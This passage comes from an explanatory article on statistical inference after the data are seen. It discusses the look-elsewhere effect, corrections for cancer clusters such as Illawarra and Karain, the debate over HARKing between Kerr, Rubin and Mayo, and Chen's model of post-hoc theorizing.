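If the target was chosen after the shot, the simplest remedy is new data. The neighbours can use the first bullet only to choose the target, then ask the man to hit patch 37 again. Because they have now named the patch in advance, a second hit has a Bayes factor of 100 and raises their confidence in his skill from 10% to 92%.

In an article from McGill University, a member of a research team describes how the team looked through many microRNAs, small molecules that help control genes, and found a combination in blood that seemed to reveal a cancer. The finding turned out to be spurious. The article recommends testing such a pattern on a different set of samples before believing it. Researchers with plenty of data can also split it in half at the start, search one half for patterns and test what they find on the other.

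For a cancer cluster, new data are harder to get. A few streets may have so few cases that waiting another ten years would not settle the question, and if there is a real cause, people will fall ill in the meantime. It is usually better to look for the same cancer in other places with the same suspected exposure.

### Counting everything that could have been picked

The alternative is to keep the old data and correct for the search. Physicists call the problem the look-elsewhere effect, and *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) reviews the ways of dealing with it. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The paper distinguishes the local p-value, which is for the exact spot where the excess appeared, from the global p-value, which is for an excess at least that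 significant anywhere in the search. On the barn, four holes have a local p-value of 1.8% and a global one of 87%.

When physicists at the ATLAS experiment found the Higgs boson, a particle whose mass they did not know beforehand, the local p-value was about 1.7 in a billion. Correcting for the range of masses they had searched made it about 100 times larger, or 1.7 in ten million, which was still easily small enough to support the discovery. The simple formula no longer works if the possible locations overlap or depend on each other, as nearby masses do. Physicists can then simulate thousands of experiments containing only background, run the full search on each, and see how often it finds an equally strong result.

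Statisticians treat this as a case of selective inference, in which people use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Other cases include searching a drug trial for a group of patients who benefited, or a brain scan for active regions.

It is hard to decide what counts as elsewhere. A student might count the masses in her own search, while the director of her laboratory could count every search anyone there has made. Grosso and colleagues think researchers should correct for their own search and state exactly what they included. They also recount how the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld counted the whole field in 1968, estimating that his colleagues were producing at least 100,000 graphs a year in which a bump might look like a new particle. At that rate, a fluctuation with a probability of 1 in 32,000 should turn up about three times a year. This is one reason particle physicists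 now demand a p-value below about 1 in 3.5 million before announcing a discovery.

Physicists of that period could also test how well they judged graphs by eye. A program called GAME hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred that a computer had simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to try it picked out two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed all the rest, including his own.

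### How many other places could have reported a cluster?

When worried people report a single cancer cluster to a health department, nobody knows how many other comparisons could have led to a report. People on any street, or at any school or workplace, could have reported a cluster of any cancer over any period. Investigators have to guess the number of possible comparisons, and *Bayesian versus frequentist statistical inference for investigating a one-off cancer cluster* shows how much depends on that guess. The paper re-examines two Australian clusters, first with p-values, the usual tool of frequentist statistics, and then with Bayes's rule.

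Twelve people had leukaemia around a coke by-products plant in the Illawarra district, where 3.49 cases would have been expected. With no correction, the p-value is 0.056%. Correcting for the roughly 50 Australian cities with a factory that produces benzene raises it to 2.8%, which is still significant. Correcting for all 647 local government areas raises it to 30%. A second cluster was at a broadcaster's studios in Brisbane, where ten women had breast cancer and 1.6 cases would have been expected. The official panel corrected for 40,000 groups of 150 women, its estimate for the whole of Australia, which gives a p-value of 44%. Correcting for 1,000 groups instead would have given 1.4%.

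The Bayesian method avoids guessing the number of comparisons, but the investigator has to specify beforehand how large an increase in risk is plausible. For Illawarra, where the benzene in the air was about a thousandth of the level known to raise the risk of leukaemia, the paper suggests a sceptical starting range of 0.67 to 1.5 times the normal rate. The 12 cases change the range to 0.95 to 1.84, which includes 1, so there may be no excess. For the studios, where the patients were fairly young and had worked there for a long time, the paper suggests a more open range of 0.29 to 4. This becomes 2.0 to 6.3, a clear excess. (The paper's text gives 1.21 to 3.03, but its table and formula give the higher figures.) With the sceptical starting range, the studios' result would also have included 1.

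The paper concludes that both methods are subjective, and that the Bayesian one makes this more explicit. That seems right, but the other workplaces still matter under the Bayesian method. The more open range implies that, before anyone counted the cases, there was more than a one in four chance that the risk at the studios was at least double the normal rate. That would be an extraordinary assumption about a typical workplace picked from 40,000. It is defensible only if the investigators had good reasons, apart from the number of cases, to suspect these studios in particular. As with the man who says he was aiming at patch 37, the starting probability has to account for the search, and it is easy to set it too high after seeing the results.

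Some clusters are so extreme that any reasonable method would rule out chance. In the Turkish village of Karain, 25 people out of fewer than 800 developed mesothelioma, a rare cancer. Gawande puts this at more than 7,000 times the expected rate, while Dini reports 20 deaths in four years and puts the rate at 9,000 times the expected one. On Gawande's numbers, a village of that size would normally have about 0.004 cases. The probability of 25 by chance is then less than 1 in 10^80, and it would still be negligible after multiplying by a trillion trillion to allow for other villages, diseases and periods. The size of the excess ruled out chance, but investigators still had to find the cause, which was erionite, a fibrous mineral plentiful in the village's soil and building materials.

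## HARKing and the dispute over hypotheses formed after the results

Researchers who find an unexpected pattern in their data can admit that it surprised them, or they can write the paper as though they had predicted it. In *HARKing* (1998), the social psychologist Norbert Kerr named the second practice, using an acronym for "hypothesizing after the results are known". His definition is narrower than that phrase, because it covers only presenting a post hoc hypothesis in a research report as if it were an a priori one.

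### What Kerr objected to

Kerr distinguished several forms of HARKing. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (Rubin, 2017) sorts them into adding and dropping hypotheses, and gives an example that does both. A psychologist expects expressing prejudice to raise people's self-esteem. She asks some volunteers to describe their negative feelings about immigrants and others to describe their positive feelings, and finds lower self-esteem in the negative group. She then writes an introduction predicting that prejudice lowers self-esteem, and never mentions her original hypothesis. Kerr also described researchers who add a hypothesis they already know the data contradict, so that the paper seems to report a contest between rival ideas.

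His article includes survey data suggesting that at least some forms of HARKing were common and that many researchers thought them improper. A likely motive is getting published. *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) reports that the 156 behavioural scientists whom Kerr and Harris surveyed believed a HARKed article had a better chance of publication. In six later surveys that Rubin collected, mostly of psychologists, between 27% and 58% of respondents admitted to HARKing at least once, with an average of 43%. One of the six asked more broadly about any change of hypothesis after data collection, which may have raised its figure, but people also tend to underreport things they are ashamed of.

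Experiments on mice give a different kind of evidence. The drug diazepam can both relieve anxiety and sedate, and researchers often measure its effect by counting how many squares of an open floor a mouse crosses. *Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety* examined 151 studies that used this count. If everyone had agreed that the count measures anxiety, researchers in 66 studies would have had to report that diazepam failed to relieve it. If everyone had agreed that it measures sedation, those in the other 85 would have had to report that the drug failed to sedate. Yet in the full collection of 206 studies, no author mentioned a result that went against expectations. Some may have had good reason to expect what they found, perhaps because they used a high dose, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

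Kerr listed twelve harms of HARKing. The main one concerns Type I errors, which are significant results where there is no real effect. He feared that researchers would build theories to explain effects that don't exist, and that these theories would be hard to get rid of. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) points out that he did not say HARKing makes Type I errors more frequent. Kerr thought an openly post hoc hypothesis was less dangerous because readers would know that it might rest entirely on the result in hand.

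Kerr also objected that a hypothesis fitted to the results had no chance of failing, and that other researchers never hear about the ideas that did fail. He argued that students come to think scientists guess right more often than they do, and that readers are entitled to an honest account. He suspected that these harms exceeded the benefits, but he conceded that the question was complex and needed research and debate.

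The debate was slow to start, and in 2011 Kerr complained that he had not noticed any. That same year, a fraud scandal and a published claim of precognition made psychologists worry about their methods, and by 2016 his article was cited more often in a year than in all the years up to 2011 combined. Reito, Christensen and Overgaard (2026), in *HARKing, transparency, and honesty in reporting*, call HARKing a recurring problem in orthopaedics, where researchers now have large patient registries to search.

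### A false report and a bad inference

In the comparison with the Texan, the results are the bullet holes and the hypotheses are the targets. In Rubin's version, the sharpshooter aims at one target, misses, rubs out that target and paints another around the hole, just as the psychologist dropped one hypothesis and added another.

HARKing is a false report of when a researcher formed a hypothesis, whereas the fallacy is a bad inference that even an honest researcher can make. Suppose an epidemiologist writes that she noticed four cases of cancer and then drew a boundary around them. She isn't HARKing, because she has told her readers what she did. But she still commits the fallacy if she treats the twentyfold excess inside the boundary as though she had chosen the boundary in advance.

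Researchers can also HARK when the data support their conclusion well. If Arthur Herbst had claimed that he suspected DES before he saw his young cancer patients, he would have misled his readers about when he formed the hypothesis, even though he was right about the drug.

Openly presenting a post hoc hypothesis is therefore not HARKing. Mohseni, in *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription*, calls this open practice THARKing, with a T for "transparent". HARKing can be unintentional. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that it can result from hindsight bias, which leads people to believe they expected a result all along.

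In one respect the Texan is a poor model for HARKing, because he never changes his claim that he is a good shot. That makes him more like a p-hacker, someone who runs several tests and reports only those that give the desired result. *Big little lies* distinguishes p-hackers, who make the data fit the hypothesis, from HARKers, who change the story to fit the data.

In a short companion piece, also called *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin imagines a sharpshooter who does change her claim. Jane aims at a target and misses. She secretly paints a new one around the hole and tells her friends she is a good shot who can't adjust for wind, as if she had known this all along. Her friends know that she trained indoors and that there was a strong crosswind. They calculate where a good shot who didn't adjust for the wind would have hit, and the hole is in that spot. Rubin concludes that the hole supports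 Jane's new claim, even though Jane thought of it after she fired.

He is right if the wind was the only possible excuse. On a wall of 100 equal patches, the Bayes factor is then 100, just as if someone had marked the patch beforehand. But there may have been ten equally plausible excuses, such as a bent sight or a heavy trigger, each of which would send the bullet to a different patch. A good shot with one of these ten problems would hit any given one of those patches only a tenth of the time, so the Bayes factor would fall to 10. Friends who hear only about the wind may not think of the other nine excuses.

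### Does the timing matter?

Philosophers were arguing about this long before Kerr. In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, Rubin (2026) quotes Deborah Mayo and David Cox, who place John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes on one side and William Whewell and Charles Sanders Peirce on the other. Mill and Keynes held that support is a logical relation between a hypothesis and the evidence, so it doesn't matter when anyone thought of the hypothesis. Whewell and Peirce held that the timing can matter, because someone may have constructed or chosen the hypothesis precisely so that it would agree with the evidence.

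Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, sides with Whewell and Peirce. In books from 1996 and 2018, she argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. She calls the lack of such a test "bad evidence, no test". The Texan's claim to be a good shot has not passed a severe test, because he would have had a bull's-eye to show however badly he shot.

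Mayo applies the same reasoning to a researcher who tests 20 hypotheses, gets a significant result only for number 13, and reports only that one. Readers will assume a 5% risk of a false alarm. But the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm, is 64% for 20 independent tests. Mayo counts the search as part of the test, so she considers 64% the true error rate and hypothesis 13 poorly tested. She recommends checking papers for hidden searches, for instance by comparing them with plans the researchers registered in advance.

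### Rubin's reply to Kerr

In 2017 Rubin, a psychologist, thought it was never acceptable to construct a hypothesis from the results and present it as a prediction. By 2022 he had changed his mind. He now argued that the twelve harms Kerr attributed to HARKing were misconceived, unproven or due to something else, or that Kerr had ignored the safeguards of peer review and public data.

Rubin argues mainly that readers can judge a hypothesis without knowing when it was formed. Suppose a researcher has some students eat an apple every day for a week, measures various outcomes, and finds that their mood improved. She then searches the literature and learns that an existing theory says vitamin C improves mood, and that apples are rich in it. In her introduction, she deduces from this that apples should improve mood. Readers can use the vitamin C argument to judge how plausible the hypothesis was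 without the new result, and then raise their confidence because of the result. Rubin sees no double counting, because the argument in the introduction doesn't depend on the experiment.

Kerr had considered and rejected this way of judging a HARKed hypothesis. He thought that once people know a result, working out how plausible it was beforehand "may be difficult or even impossible". Rubin replies that scientists must give public reasons for their estimates, and that others can check those reasons.

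This answers the worry about hindsight better than the worry about searching. The researcher in his example measured several outcomes. If the students had slept better instead, she could have looked for a theory about sleep. Her readers can judge the vitamin C argument on its merits, but they don't know how many other arguments she would have been equally ready to write. Rubin says that hiding the number of tests is separate from hiding the date of the hypothesis. That is true by definition, but readers who know that she formed the hypothesis afterwards know to ask what else she measured. This makes the timing worth reporting, although Rubin compares it to the colour of the researcher's socks, which nobody needs to report.

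Rubin's own figures suggest that the two kinds of hiding often go together. Kerr had feared that accepting HARKing would encourage other bad practices, so Rubin reanalysed a survey of 217 German psychologists to see whether those who HARKed also did other questionable things. HARKing correlated significantly with only three of nine other practices, and not with falsifying data, which gives little support to the idea that it leads to fraud. (Rubin gives the average correlation as 0.06, but the nine he lists average 0.13.) However, the three practices are all ways of hiding a search: leaving out some of a study's measures, reporting only the studies that "worked", and deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how that changed the results.

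Some of Rubin's other replies are stronger. Kerr had argued that HARKed hypotheses fail, "at least in a narrow, temporal sense", Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific hypothesis must be open to refutation. Rubin answers that a black swan refutes "all swans are white" no matter when someone thought of the hypothesis. That leaves Kerr's narrower point, that a study is a poor test of a hypothesis it suggested. Rubin also blames the overly rosy picture of science on journals that prefer significant results. They would go on rejecting papers that report failed predictions even if nobody HARKed.

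### Twenty tests, one significant result

In 2026 Rubin responded to Mayo's example. He accepts the 64% as a figure for the 20 tests together, but argues that it doesn't apply to the researcher's claim, which was only about hypothesis 13. The test of that hypothesis gives a false alarm 5% of the time, whatever else she tested. He compares this to a drug test on 20 athletes. If one result is positive, reporting only that result doesn't make that athlete's test any less accurate.

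A numerical example supports the analogy. Suppose one athlete in ten takes the drug, and the test identifies every user but wrongly flags 5% of non-users. An athlete who tests positive then has a 69% chance of being a user, whether the laboratory tested him alone or with 19 others. When the hypotheses are as separate as the athletes, Rubin is right and Mayo's verdict on number 13 is too harsh.

The situation is different when all the tests bear on the same claim. Rubin discusses a 2011 cartoon by Randall Munroe in which researchers test 20 colours of jelly bean and find a significant link with acne only for green. They could then report only the green result and conclude that jelly beans cause acne. Rubin grants that leaving out the other 19 results biases this conclusion if they are evidence against it. But he thinks readers may also regard them as no evidence either way, for instance if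 the studies were too small to detect much.

That second option doesn't work, at least if all colours would have the same effect. Suppose each study had only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. The green result is then four times as probable if jelly beans cause acne as if they don't (20% against 5%). Each of the other 19 results is slightly more probable if they don't (95% against 80%). Together, the 20 results favour the conclusion that jelly beans don't cause acne by about 6.5 to 1, but if the other 19 are left out, the green result favours the opposite conclusion by 4 to 1.

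The Texan is in the same position as the jelly bean researchers, because he would have made the same claim about his skill wherever the bullet went. Rubin agrees that this claim fails. He maintains only that the Texan can correctly calculate how often random shots would hit the painted target. That calculation does not show whether he can shoot well. Mayo and Rubin therefore agree that the Texan's claim fails, but they disagree about whether the search spoils the statistical test itself or only the wider conclusion that people draw from it.

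Rubin's more practical objection to Mayo's error rate is that nobody can know the true rate, because a researcher determined to find something might have run 30 tests, or 100, if the first 20 had all failed. Investigators of cancer clusters face the same difficulty. This is a good reason to distrust any exact figure, but it doesn't justify proceeding as if there had been only one test.

Mohseni argues that neither error rates nor severity can show how reliable published findings are, because both leave out how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand. If only one athlete in 100 takes the drug, an athlete who tests positive has a 17% chance of being guilty instead of 69%. A researcher who searches widely may turn up implausible hypotheses, and presenting them as predictions leads readers to think they were more plausible before the results. HARKing can also make findings more reliable, if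 researchers' first guesses are implausible and the hypotheses they choose afterwards are better supported. Mohseni still doesn't defend the practice, because it withholds information from people who need it.

### The best of a hundred ideas

Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, asks instead how to find good ideas. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models research as choosing one idea from many, such as a strategy for picking shares. Each idea has a true quality, which nobody can see, and a measured quality, which is the true quality plus a random error. Theory rules out some of the ideas. A researcher who theorizes first picks one of the remaining ideas at random, while one who theorizes afterwards looks at the data and picks the idea with the highest measured quality.

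Chen proves two lemmas about the idea with the highest score:

1. Its measured quality is, on average, higher than its true quality. An idea that comes top has usually had some luck as well as merit.
2. Its true quality is, on average, higher than that of an idea picked at random from those the theory allows.

He illustrates this with a simulation of 100 ideas in which merit and luck each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If theory rules out none of the ideas, the winner's score averages about 3.5 and its merit about 1.8, while an idea picked at random averages zero on both. Choosing the winner after seeing the scores therefore makes it look about twice as good as it is, but it is still much better than a random pick.

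Chen shows that scores can stay inflated even if everyone makes honest predictions. Suppose researchers write down a theory for every idea before seeing any data, but readers have time only for the most impressive result. The idea that becomes famous is the same one that a single researcher would have picked after looking at all the scores, so readers who take its score at face value will overrate it, even though nobody has HARKed.

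In this simple model, choosing afterwards always finds the better idea. Theorizing first can work better once theories differ in quality. If theorists must commit before seeing the data, those with bad theories will usually pick poor ideas and get weak results, which nobody publishes. Chen calls the gain from this filtering Darwinian Learning. If theorists can look first, a bad theory doesn't hurt their chances of publication, because they can pick whatever scored highest. But looking at the data also helps people choose better ideas, which Chen calls Statistical Learning. Theorizing first works better when the gain from Darwinian Learning is larger.

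Looking at the data first leads to worse published ideas when theories differ greatly in quality and the data are noisy. In one of Chen's simulations, half the theories are useless and the other half can rule out the worst 98% of ideas in advance. Published ideas are 30% worse if researchers look at the data first than if they form hypotheses first. The two methods do equally well when the good theories can rule out only the worst 75%, and below that it is better to look first. More informative data also favour looking first.

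Chen thinks economists should usually look at the data before choosing a hypothesis, rather than follow a plan written before the analysis, because economics now has large datasets and theories of fairly similar quality. He assumes that somebody will eventually test the chosen idea on new data. His advice suits someone who wants the best share-picking strategy better than someone who needs to know how much a drug helps, because an inflated estimate matters more for the drug.

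The model also gives researchers no reason to HARK, since they can pick the best idea afterwards and say that they did. In the simulation with 100 ideas, a reader who knew that luck and merit varied equally could correct any score by halving it, regardless of when the researcher chose the idea. Few readers know that much about a real field, and an author who claims to have predicted the winner encourages them to accept the full score of 3.5.
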